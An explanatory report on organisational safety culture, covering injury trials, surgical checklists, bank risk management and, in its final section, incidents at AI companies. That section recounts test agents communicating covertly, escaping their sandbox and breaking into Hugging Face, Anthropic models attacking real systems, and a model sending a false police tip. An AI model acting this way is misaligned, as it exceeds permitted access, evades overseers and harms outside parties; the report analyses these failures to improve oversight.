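Min, Jang and colleagues' Korean survey, *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* (2024), similarly found that workplaces with trade unions or safety committees had a better safety climate but more reported injuries. Their staff may recognise or admit injuries more readily, or unions and committees may be more common where the work is dangerous. Among all 5,512 workers, those who described a poor climate had 2.2 times the odds of injury, after adjustment for unions, committees and other factors. But only 77 people had been injured, and all answers were self-reported. When Min and colleagues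 divided workers by type of job, the link was statistically significant only among white-collar workers.

One way round the paradox is to compare internal reports with outcomes that the company can't hide. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) did this with more than a million reports to hotlines that NAVEX Global runs for American public companies. The reports covered problems such as harassment, theft and false accounting. Companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher had about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20 per cent less in settlements. They also faced fewer government fines.

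If more reports mainly meant more wrongdoing, these companies should have had more lawsuits. The finding is fairly strong evidence that managers shouldn't treat a busy hotline as a bad sign. It is weaker evidence that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and obey the law for other reasons.

The nuclear results are consistent with this, even though plants with better culture scores had fewer complaints to the NRC in 2011. People who complain to a regulator have often given up on the company, whereas people who report to a manager usually still expect an answer. A company that wants to track its own culture should therefore count complaints to regulators and reports to managers separately.

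### Strong risk officers and bank losses

Banks offer another comparison because they can't easily hide their losses in a crisis. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong risk management was at about 70 of the largest American bank holding companies. It included whether the bank had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

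Banks with higher index scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on the worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, banks with high scores in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

Pay is a useful measure of a risk officer's power because it is harder to fake than a policy document. A risk officer who earns a tenth as much as the head of trading will probably lose arguments with them. But cautious directors may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer is more a sign of caution than a cause of it. Ellul and Yerramilli used several statistical methods to address this problem, though none is as convincing as assigning risk officers at random would be.

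Research by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz (2012) gives the objection some support. Banks whose shares did badly in the financial crisis of 1998 tended to do badly again in 2007 and 2008, even if they had changed their chief executive. A lasting risk culture may explain this, but these banks also tended to grow faster and to rely more on borrowed money.

### What a clean record can show

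Losses, injuries and shutdowns happen often enough to compare, but disasters are mostly too rare. A company that has never had a disaster may cite its record as proof that it is safe. The rule of three, the calculation behind the limit on the meltdown rate at American reactors, shows how much such a record can prove.

If the chance of a disaster is *p* each year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The rule gives the highest *p* for which that chance is at least 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 puts this *p* at roughly 3/*n*.

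After 30 years without a disaster, the yearly risk could therefore still be as high as 10 per cent. The approximation is poor for very short records, but an exact calculation for five years without a disaster gives an upper limit of 45 per cent a year. A company would need about 3,000 years without a disaster to show from its record alone that its risk is below one in 1,000 a year.

A clean record is just as poor a guide to which companies are safer. Suppose one company has a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year and another has a 0.1 per cent chance. The first is ten times as likely to have a disaster in any given year, but it still has a 90 per cent chance of getting through a decade without one, compared with 99 per cent for the second.

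Pooling the records of many companies helps, but it gives only an average and can't identify the dangerous ones. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. If a company keeps changing what it makes or how it works, records from its early years are even less useful for predicting next year's risk.

Researchers therefore count smaller events, which works only if those events have the same causes as disasters. Injuries often have different causes. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. The rig exploded that night, killing 11 people.

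### A good survey before a blowout

Surveys could in principle detect a dangerous culture before the first disaster, but they failed to on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform in the North Sea. On 28 November 2004, gas escaped from a well and rose through the seabed beneath the platform. Helicopters evacuated most of the 216 people on board, while a small crew stayed and stopped the flow by pumping heavy mud into the well. Nobody was hurt, but Norway's safety regulator considered it one of the most serious incidents in the country's offshore industry.

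Stian Antonsen (2009), a Norwegian safety researcher, compared the investigations with a favourable safety culture survey carried out on the platform before the blowout. Investigators found that people had failed to follow requirements, assessed risks poorly and received too little attention from managers. The survey had not revealed these problems, and Antonsen doubted that such surveys could predict which organisations were heading for a major accident.

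Staff may have given the answers they thought the company wanted, or they may have answered honestly and been wrong. If a crew has come to see a shortcut as normal, its members will say they follow the rules, and their high score will be a result of the problem. NASA's engineers might have given similar answers about O-rings in 1985.

The survey's failure may look worse in hindsight than it was, because the investigators knew about the blowout and were looking for faults. A single platform can't show how often surveys miss such problems, but it does show that a good score doesn't rule them out, so somebody should check whether people work the way they say they do.

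## Trials of programmes meant to change safety culture

Trials can show what happens when a company tries to improve its culture, which correlations between culture and accidents cannot. They introduce a programme in some teams and compare them with teams that carry on as before. In several trials, the programme changed how supervisors talked and how workers behaved, at least for a few months, and in a few it reduced minor injuries. No trial has shown that such a programme prevents major accidents. Some celebrated results from hospitals looked weaker once researchers had a comparison group.

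### Persuading people or changing equipment

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) is a Campbell review of 100 studies, which covered 120 attempts to make workplaces safer. Sixteen studies were randomised trials, 30 compared workplaces that changed something with workplaces that didn't, without random assignment, and 54 followed injuries or behaviour over time. The researchers rated about a third of the studies as high quality. Their searches ended in July 2015, so the review leaves out newer trials.

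The review includes 11 programmes meant to change safety climate or norms, but no study of an attempt to change safety culture itself. Most of the programmes set targets for a group and told its members how they were doing, or coached their supervisors. The evidence from trials is therefore mostly about climate and a few habits that might eventually change a culture.

The table gives some of the review's results. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer injuries with the programme.

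| Programme | Odds ratio for injury | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Safer equipment, non-randomised studies, up to a year | 0.28 | 0.10–0.75 |
| Safer hospital needles, one randomised trial | 0.72 | 0.29–1.83 |
| Inspections, one non-randomised study, up to a year | 0.86 | 0.77–0.95 |
| Inspections in Ontario, one randomised trial | 0.99 | 0.90–1.09 |
| Feedback for supervisors, one trial, minor injuries only | 0.25 | 0.11–0.58 |
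| Group targets and feedback, one construction study | 1.13 | 0.23–5.57 |
| Lessons and lectures, three studies | 0.90 | 0.56–1.46 |

A single trial produced the table's figure for supervisor feedback, which makes it look as effective as safer equipment. Across all the studies, Dyreborg and colleagues found strong evidence that engineering changes reduce injuries. They found only limited evidence that programmes aimed at supervisors have a small to moderate effect, and limited evidence that group targets and feedback have no effect. Inspections and penalties seem to help slightly, though the review's text and summary table give different odds ratios for their effect after three years (0.77 and 0.96). A small effect can still prevent many injuries if a law covers a whole country.

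Safer equipment works best when staff don't have to choose to use it. Two hospital studies found large drops in needle injuries after hospitals switched to safer devices and removed the old ones. The drop was smaller at a Texas hospital where staff could still use the old needles.

Two studies of loggers in West Virginia make a similar comparison. The odds of injury at companies that began felling trees with machines instead of chainsaws were about a quarter of those at companies that didn't. A state programme that gave company representatives eight hours of training and sent people to check their sites had no measurable effect (odds ratio 1.00). The companies that could afford the machines may have differed in other ways, and the training study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but those problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

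Talking about safety can also reduce accidents, depending on who does the talking. A Swedish telephone company tried four ways of reducing its drivers' road accidents and compared each with a control group over two years. The odds ratio for accidents was 0.53 for group discussions, 0.60 for driver training and 0.72 for group bonuses. It was 1.39 for a campaign of films, leaflets and meetings, so the campaign may have increased accidents, though that result was not statistically significant. In the discussions, 8 to 15 drivers met three times for about an hour, led by a colleague from their own unit, and the company had agreed to follow up their suggestions. Dyreborg and colleagues worried that the discussions might have changed how often drivers reported accidents. This problem is more obvious with the bonuses, because each reported accident cost the driver's whole group money.

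### Feedback for supervisors

The table's figure for supervisors comes from a trial by Dov Zohar, the psychologist who introduced the measure of safety climate (*Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, 2002). Researchers repeatedly asked workers at an industrial plant about their latest conversation with their supervisor. Every week they told each supervisor how many of these conversations had dealt with safety. The supervisors' own managers received the same figures and used them to make clear that safety was a high priority.

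When the trial began, 9 per cent of the conversations mentioned safety. According to a later summary in Zohar and Luria (2003), *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, the share soon rose to about 58 per cent. The 18 groups whose supervisors received feedback had fewer minor injuries afterwards, while the rate in 18 comparison groups did not change. Zohar counted only injuries that justified a visit to the plant's infirmary. Earplug use and safety climate scores also improved.

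This is the best evidence that such a programme can reduce injuries, but it comes from one plant with about 190 workers in each half of the trial. Dyreborg and colleagues describe the assignment of groups as only quasi-random. Workers who know that their supervisor now has to care about safety might also hesitate to visit the infirmary with a cut hand. The increase in earplug use suggests that people did change how they worked, so reduced reporting is less likely to explain the whole fall in injuries.

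Zohar and Luria then tried a similar programme at three more companies, where it also involved senior managers. One was an oil refinery with 121 workers and 13 supervisors. In the section that refined the oil, the share of conversations about safety rose from about 35 per cent to 50 per cent during three months of feedback. It kept rising after the feedback ended and settled at around 70 per cent within four months. The managers had also seen figures showing that output hadn't suffered, which may have made it easier for them to keep asking about safety. The refinery had no comparison group, so something else could have caused part of the change.

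Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, ran a stricter test at a heavy manufacturing company. They used a random number generator to divide 26 teams (364 workers) into two groups of 13. They departed from the random assignment only once, when a supervisor who was about to retire refused to take part and they swapped that team with one from the other group.

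Students telephoned seven to nine workers in each team at random times during the working day and asked how much their supervisor had seemed to care about safety, speed and teamwork when they last spoke. Thirteen supervisors then saw their own results as a bar chart in two private sessions, six weeks apart, and set target scores for next time. Graduate students with about an hour's training ran the sessions, which took 30 to 45 minutes each. The other 13 supervisors received no feedback until the trial was over.

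| Measure | With feedback: before → after | Without feedback: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Workers' reports of their own safe behaviour (1–5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 |
| Safety audit (1–10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

The audits provide the most convincing evidence. Two outside consultants walked round each team's area and scored hazards such as unsafe tools and poor fire protection, without knowing which supervisors had received feedback. Workers' reports of their own behaviour are weaker evidence, because the workers had taken part in telephone interviews about safety and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. That might also explain why reported behaviour improved a little in the teams without feedback.

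The trial did not measure injuries or output. Workers said their supervisors put much less emphasis on speed after the feedback, but without output figures the trial can't show whether the safer teams also produced less. One set of published figures must contain a mistake, because average scores for messages about teamwork are as low as 0.77 on a scale that starts at 1. This doesn't affect the audits, but it is a reason to repeat the study.

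The researchers took their last measurements six to eight weeks after the programme ended. They had planned another round after a year but had to cancel it when the company changed owners.

### Training a whole team

Programmes with more elements don't necessarily do better. Hammer, Truxillo and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of a Workplace Intervention Targeting Psychosocial Risk Factors*, tested a combined programme for construction and utility workers in a city's public works department. They randomly assigned 11 work groups to the programme and left ten unchanged.

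Supervisors first took an hour of computer training on supporting their staff's family lives and talking about safety. For two weeks they recorded on an iPod how often they did what they had learned. Each team then spent four hours with a facilitator working out how to plan jobs better and wrote its own action plan. The supervisor reviewed the plan with the team after 30, 60 and 90 days.

After 60 days, every team reported some or great improvement in its focus on safety. But a survey a year after the first found no significant difference between the programme groups and the other groups in how well workers said they followed safety rules or how often they volunteered to help with safety. Average blood pressure was about 2 mmHg lower in the programme groups, perhaps because their workers were less stressed. The trial did not measure injuries.

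Hammer and colleagues point out that workers rated their own compliance at 4.14 out of 5 before the programme began, which left little room for that rating to rise. This is a fair defence of the programme, but it also suggests that a survey was the wrong way to test it. The teams' favourable reports after 60 days are a warning to any company that judges its safety programme by asking participants whether it helped.

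Other trials have also produced mixed results. Dyreborg and colleagues describe a programme at six metal-industry sites in which owners held four meetings with workers and received coaching. Workers' views of safety improved on six of eight measures at those sites, but on seven of the eight at the comparison sites. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn found a better result in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, an experiment with 520 employees at five healthcare organisations. Scores for safety climate and behaviour were higher after the programme than in the comparison group. They noted that only a handful of earlier studies had tested such programmes, and that most of those had tried to change what supervisors did.

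### Intensive care in Michigan and England

Hospitals have tried these ideas on a much larger scale. In Michigan, Peter Pronovost and colleagues worked with intensive care units to prevent infections from catheters, the thin tubes that doctors place in large veins. Staff followed five steps: wash their hands, cover the patient with a full sterile drape and wear sterile clothing, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove catheters the patient no longer needs. If a doctor skipped a step, a nurse could stop the procedure unless it was an emergency. Each unit also ran a programme to improve its safety culture.

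The results, published in 2006, made the project famous. Across 103 units, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. The rate was still low after three years in the units that kept reporting. But the project had no comparison group, and the researchers introduced the checklist and the culture programme together, so the results can't show how much either contributed.

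England's version, Matching Michigan, started in different groups of units at different times, so units still waiting for training could serve as a comparison. Julian Bion and colleagues reported in 2013 that infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to about 1.5 per 1,000 catheter-days over 20 months, close to Michigan's final rate. But the rate also fell in the units that were still waiting, and the decline didn't speed up after training. Infections caught before patients reached intensive care, which the programme didn't address, fell as well.

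English hospitals were already under heavy pressure to reduce infections, so rates would probably have fallen without the programme. Without the waiting units for comparison, the programme would have looked like another success on Michigan's scale. The comparison is imperfect because those units knew the programme was coming and some may have started early. The English result makes the size of the original project's effect much less certain, but it doesn't prove that the project achieved nothing, because Michigan's rate began twice as high and fell further.

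A broader British programme, the Safer Patients Initiative, had a similar result. It tried to improve leadership, communication and many kinds of care. A 2011 study by Amirta Benning and colleagues compared participating hospitals with others and found that many aspects of care had improved in both groups, with little sign that the programme had added to the improvement.

### The surgical checklist

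Teams using the World Health Organization's surgical checklist pause three times. They confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation, introduce themselves, mention any concerns, and count the instruments and sponges before the patient leaves the operating theatre. The introductions are meant to make it easier for a junior nurse to speak up later, much as crew resource management does for a first officer.

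Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing nearly 4,000 patients treated after its introduction with a similar number treated before. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and major complications from 11 to 7 per cent. Like the Michigan project, this study had no control group.

Ontario then made hospitals report publicly on whether they used surgical checklists. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes for more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. The results were consistent with a fall in deaths of up to about 20 per cent, but not with the near halving that Haynes and colleagues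 had found.

Hospitals in Ontario reported using the surgical checklist in almost every operation. Those figures would be the same whether the whole team stopped to talk or a nurse ticked every box while the surgeon was still washing. Superficial use may therefore explain the poor result, but supporters of the checklist could explain any failure this way unless someone observes how teams use it.

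In a Norwegian trial, Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist in random order across surgical departments at two hospitals, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. An earlier study by Haugen and colleagues at one of the hospitals had found that the checklist made little difference to staff's answers about safety culture. The checklist may therefore have made operations safer by getting people to check things they would sometimes have forgotten, without changing the culture much.

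### Reports of harm falling to zero

Many American hospitals have also tried to copy high-reliability organisations. Their main measure is the rate of serious safety events, in which staff depart from the normal standard of care and a patient suffers more than minor, temporary harm. Cincinnati Children's Hospital reported in 2012 that its rate had fallen from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient-days after it trained staff to prevent errors and changed how it investigated them. One hospital group reported that its rate fell to zero over nine years.

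A fall to zero is surprising in an organisation as complicated as a hospital, and it is hard to interpret because of how that group counts events. Staff must first file a report. One of the hospital's own risk specialists then reads it and decides whether to ask the chief medical officer for an investigation. The group had no formal process for teaching doctors to file reports, so most doctors told a nurse, who filed one for them. An event can go uncounted at any of these steps, and whether care departed from the normal standard is partly a matter of opinion.

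Patients may have become much safer, since the group also taught staff to report more, which should have raised the count. But the people responsible for the programme also decided what counted as a failure, and there was no comparison group. This does not mean that anyone hid harm, but independent reviews of randomly chosen patient records, in hospitals with and without the programme, would be a much better test.

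### Bankers who tossed coins

Finance has no comparable trials of safety programmes, but one well-known experiment tested whether a bank's culture can make its employees less honest. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal (2014) studied 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked half of them about their work at the bank and the other half about everyday matters such as watching television. They then asked all 128 to toss a coin ten times, unobserved, and report the results. Each winning toss could earn an employee about $20.

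Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but honest reports should average 50 per cent wins. Bankers who had answered questions about television reported winning 51.6 per cent of their tosses, and those who had thought about their jobs reported winning 58.2 per cent. This suggests that the second group misreported about 16 per cent of their losing tosses, and the first about 3 per cent. People from other industries didn't cheat more when reminded of their jobs. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the business culture of banking undermines honesty.

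In a 2019 study of bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo found no significant increase in cheating after the reminder. Cohn and colleagues replied that many banks had refused to take part, and that banks with an honest culture might be more likely to agree. That is possible, but the same objection applies to the original experiment, which relied on one willing bank.

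Both results could be right if banks' cultures differ, as supervisors of risk culture assume. But even if the 2014 result is right for that bank, it shows only that a few questions can affect what people do minutes later, not that a bank could make its staff more honest for years by changing its culture.

### Behaviour, minor injuries and major accidents

The strength of the evidence depends on what a programme is supposed to improve.

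| Outcome | Evidence that programmes help |
|---|---|
| What supervisors say and how workers behave | Moderate: several controlled trials found improvements over weeks or months, but others did not |
| Minor injuries and road accidents | Limited: good results at one plant and one telephone company, and few attempts to repeat them |
| Infections and surgical complications | Mixed: large falls without comparison groups, and smaller or uncertain effects with them |
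| Major accidents | None from trials |

The last row is unlikely to change. Suppose one site in 1,000 has a major accident each year, and a programme could halve that risk. A trial would need about 47,000 sites in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Even then, it would expect only about 47 accidents in one group and 24 in the other. Like the rule of three, this calculation helps explain why only four studies in the Campbell review measured deaths separately.

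Expecting these programmes to prevent disasters therefore means assuming that the habits that prevent cut hands also prevent explosions. Deepwater Horizon's good injury record before the explosion gives reason to doubt this. The assumption is more plausible for a programme that gets supervisors to talk about the specific hazards that could cause a disaster.

The more successful programmes asked for specific, countable actions, such as mentioning safety in a conversation or covering a patient with a sterile drape. Someone other than the person being assessed usually supplied the information, and managers used it. For example, workers described what their supervisors had said, and nurses watched the doctors. Hammer and colleagues' programme had specific actions and regular meetings, but supervisors recorded their own performance, which may be one reason it had less effect than Zohar's. No trial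 has tested these features separately, so their importance is partly guesswork.

Few controlled trials followed people for long. The Swedish drivers still had fewer accidents after two years, but Zohar and Polachek's evidence stops after two months. Some benefits depend on continued effort. Dyreborg and colleagues describe a programme that provided training and lifting equipment to prevent injuries to staff who lift patients. Back injuries fell while the programme was being introduced, but fell less afterwards, as funds ran short and people lost interest.

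At a metalworking site in Norway, the improvement lasted much longer. The company made eye protection compulsory and dismissed anyone who refused to wear it after two warnings. Eye injuries fell at once from 6.09 to 0.42 per million hours worked, and the rate was still low ten years later.

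## Incidents and staff testimony at AI companies

No public inquiry with powers like the Rogers Commission's has yet examined a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models). Evidence of how these companies treat warnings comes from company disclosures, outside investigations, named testimony and anonymous reports. Most of it concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. OpenAI staff saw signs of the company's best-documented incident almost eight weeks before anyone stopped it. Anthropic's harder problem seems to have been noticing that anything had gone wrong. Both companies have also stopped or delayed valuable work on safety grounds, mostly after an incident.

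### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

The best-known named testimony comes from Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's "Superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. He resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same week. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He also said the team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing resources. This second complaint is more useful because someone with access to the company's records could check it.

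The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He said he hadn't known about the clause that allowed it to do so, and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing such terms, which senior executives, including Altman, had signed. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from the promise.

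In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The group wanted companies to stop using agreements to silence people with concerns about risk, to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it welcomed rigorous debate, and it created an anonymous hotline, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

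Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, later told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI remained at the company. He did not think those who left had coordinated their departures, which he described as "people sort of individually giving up".

### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they had been leaving one another notes on a shared internal service.

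Most of the known dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Two other sources add earlier warnings. A New York Times article, republished in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), describes e-mails that its reporters saw. Fortune (2026) covers outside researchers' findings about a German wiki where the agents posted messages, and the software developer Simon Willison gives its dates.

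| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two OpenAI employees worried that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests | Executives told them the tests had to move quickly | Anonymous report, based on e-mails |
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response apparently did not learn of it | Company disclosure |
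| 2 to 22 June | A moderator found agents' posts on the German wiki | Deleted pages; the activity stopped on 22 June after visits linked to OpenAI | Outside investigation |
| 27 June | A security alert led on-call staff to the test and its message board | Advised that the test could continue | Company disclosure |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the internal service | Took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July | Company disclosure |
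| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected | Company disclosure |
| 19 to 21 July | Another alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity | Stopped the test, informed Hugging Face and told the public | Company disclosure |

OpenAI decided to stop the test about 54 days after the message board was first seen. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after on-call staff had let the test continue. OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July, the day of the alert, and informed the public two days later.

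The delay had at least two causes. In May, the people who saw the message board either didn't report it widely enough or told people who didn't pass it on. Six weeks later, the leaders who dealt with the damaged service still didn't understand that agents were communicating, so they could restart the tests without knowing about the main danger. NASA's managers were similarly uninformed when they cancelled the request for photographs of Columbia.

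The decision on 27 June was a different kind of failure, because the on-call staff knew about the message board. They may have found the alert easy to explain, since agents taking a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. If so, they were judging the behaviour by what was normal for that test, much as shuttle managers judged foam strikes by earlier flights. Their decision also looks worse in hindsight, because nobody knew that day that the agents would attack another company.

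OpenAI accepts some of this criticism. It wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and passed them on had contributed to the incident. The admission is fairly credible because it is embarrassing. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate offers limited reassurance, because on-call staff had already received an alert two weeks before the break-in.

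OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts addresses that problem more directly. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like the dispatcher's signature in aviation, this puts the burden of proof on people who want to continue. The rule would have helped on 27 June only if someone had classed the alert as severe.

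### How much outsiders could check

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and later reviewed Anthropic's risk report, investigated the break-in with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The investigators made a two-day visit, then two more visits after pointing out gaps in their data (METR, 2026). They took no payment from OpenAI.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that about 700 joined the attack. But their agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what they did not examine, including OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. Their work therefore confirms that the incident was serious, but it doesn't establish who at OpenAI knew what, or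 when.

The researchers didn't need OpenAI's permission for their findings about the German wiki. They inferred from the visits that OpenAI employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. If they are right, some employees knew in June that agents were posting on an outside website, while the leaders of incident response still didn't understand in July that agents were communicating. But records of visits can't show what the visitors understood or whom they told.

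Legal investigations may eventually produce better evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

### Deadlines and monitoring

The two employees' e-mails are the most direct evidence of production pressure at an AI company, because reporters read the messages instead of relying on anyone's memory. The Straits Times reports that executives wanted the tests done as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

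OpenAI has since disclosed that the system it uses to monitor models' written reasoning wasn't running on the tests that led to the break-in. The e-mails and this disclosure both describe poor monitoring of tests, but they don't prove that acting on the e-mails would have prevented the break-in, because executives might have improved monitoring elsewhere. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly when people report problems.

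Other evidence of pressure is weaker. techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi* quotes an anonymous employee who told the Washington Post in 2024 that colleagues had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". After the break-in, news reports said that OpenAI had broken up the team that prepared for its models' most serious risks. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* reports that the company denied this and said it was streamlining before selling shares to the public. Giving each risk to a specialist team might work just as well, so the reorganisation alone is poor evidence that OpenAI put profit ahead of safety.

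AI companies also face outside pressure not to slow down. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. President Trump called such proposals a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and political support to one that doesn't.

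### Anthropic's 81 days

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Anthropic announced that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company blamed a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, which had left a test connected to the internet. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation. Anthropic eventually searched 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

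Anthropic judged the misbehaviour to be limited because the models kept to their exercises and didn't hide what they had done. The company was assessing its own product, but it also published at least some evidence that could count against its assessment. In a transcript from a follow-up experiment, a model continued its attack after receiving stronger hints that the target was real.

A more awkward disclosure followed on 9 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages on 18 July. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model sent an invented tip through a police form. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide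 tip"*.

The police had marked the tip as spam and didn't investigate it, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) recounts that they still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out filling in forms.

The two dates don't show how much of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip and how much came between noticing it and telling the police. The remedy could be better monitoring or clearer duties to report, depending on which step was slow. Anthropic's response suggests that detection was the larger problem, because the company turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

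Anthropic had already been looking for incidents since the summer. Its July announcement covered cybersecurity tests. The false tip came from a routine exercise with a less capable model, which may be why it took longer to discover. Anthropic decided to cut off internet access for every internal evaluation, a broader remedy than Credit Suisse's piecemeal repairs.

### Launches and training runs that companies stopped

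The clearest case of a safety concern changing a decision came in late September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that the company did so after the model failed its own safety tests. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*, identifies the model as GPT-6.1 Astra. The table lists this and other decisions that the two companies have announced or confirmed.

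| Decision | Reason given | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training of models meant for release for two weeks | The break-in and the abilities of its next models | Company disclosure |
| OpenAI put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold | To gather evidence that its models and safeguards were safe | Company disclosure |
| OpenAI paused some Astra and cybersecurity research | Astra's possible hacking ability | Company disclosure |
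| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model failed safety tests | News reports of a company decision |
| Anthropic turned off live internet access in internal evaluations | Unintended actions on real websites | Company disclosure |
| Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model | To improve security | Company statement to a reporter |

The cancelled launch is stronger evidence than most of the others because outsiders could see that OpenAI didn't release the model. OpenAI also gave up income or publicity, and it acted on a test result before that version reached the public.

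But a single cancellation doesn't show how OpenAI sets its safety standards. Outsiders would need to know how badly the model failed and whether earlier models had passed by narrow margins. State officials were also investigating the company that month, and it faced intense public scrutiny, so it might have decided differently under less pressure.

OpenAI's two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error from rewards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* both report the pause, but they rely on OpenAI's announcement, so the second article adds little confirmation. OpenAI said it had moved staff to security and safety work and accepted significant costs and delays.

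Most of these decisions came after models had attacked or misled people outside the company. They are good evidence that the companies can take concrete action after an incident, but weaker evidence that an employee with a well-founded concern could get the same result before one. OpenAI executives received an e-mail raising such a concern months before July, and they continued the tests.

### Resignation, dismissal and public dissent

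In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and publicly criticised the company's safety practices. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. This named testimony is unusually valuable because the colleagues still had jobs to lose. The same month, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote publicly, quoting an essay by Amodei, that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

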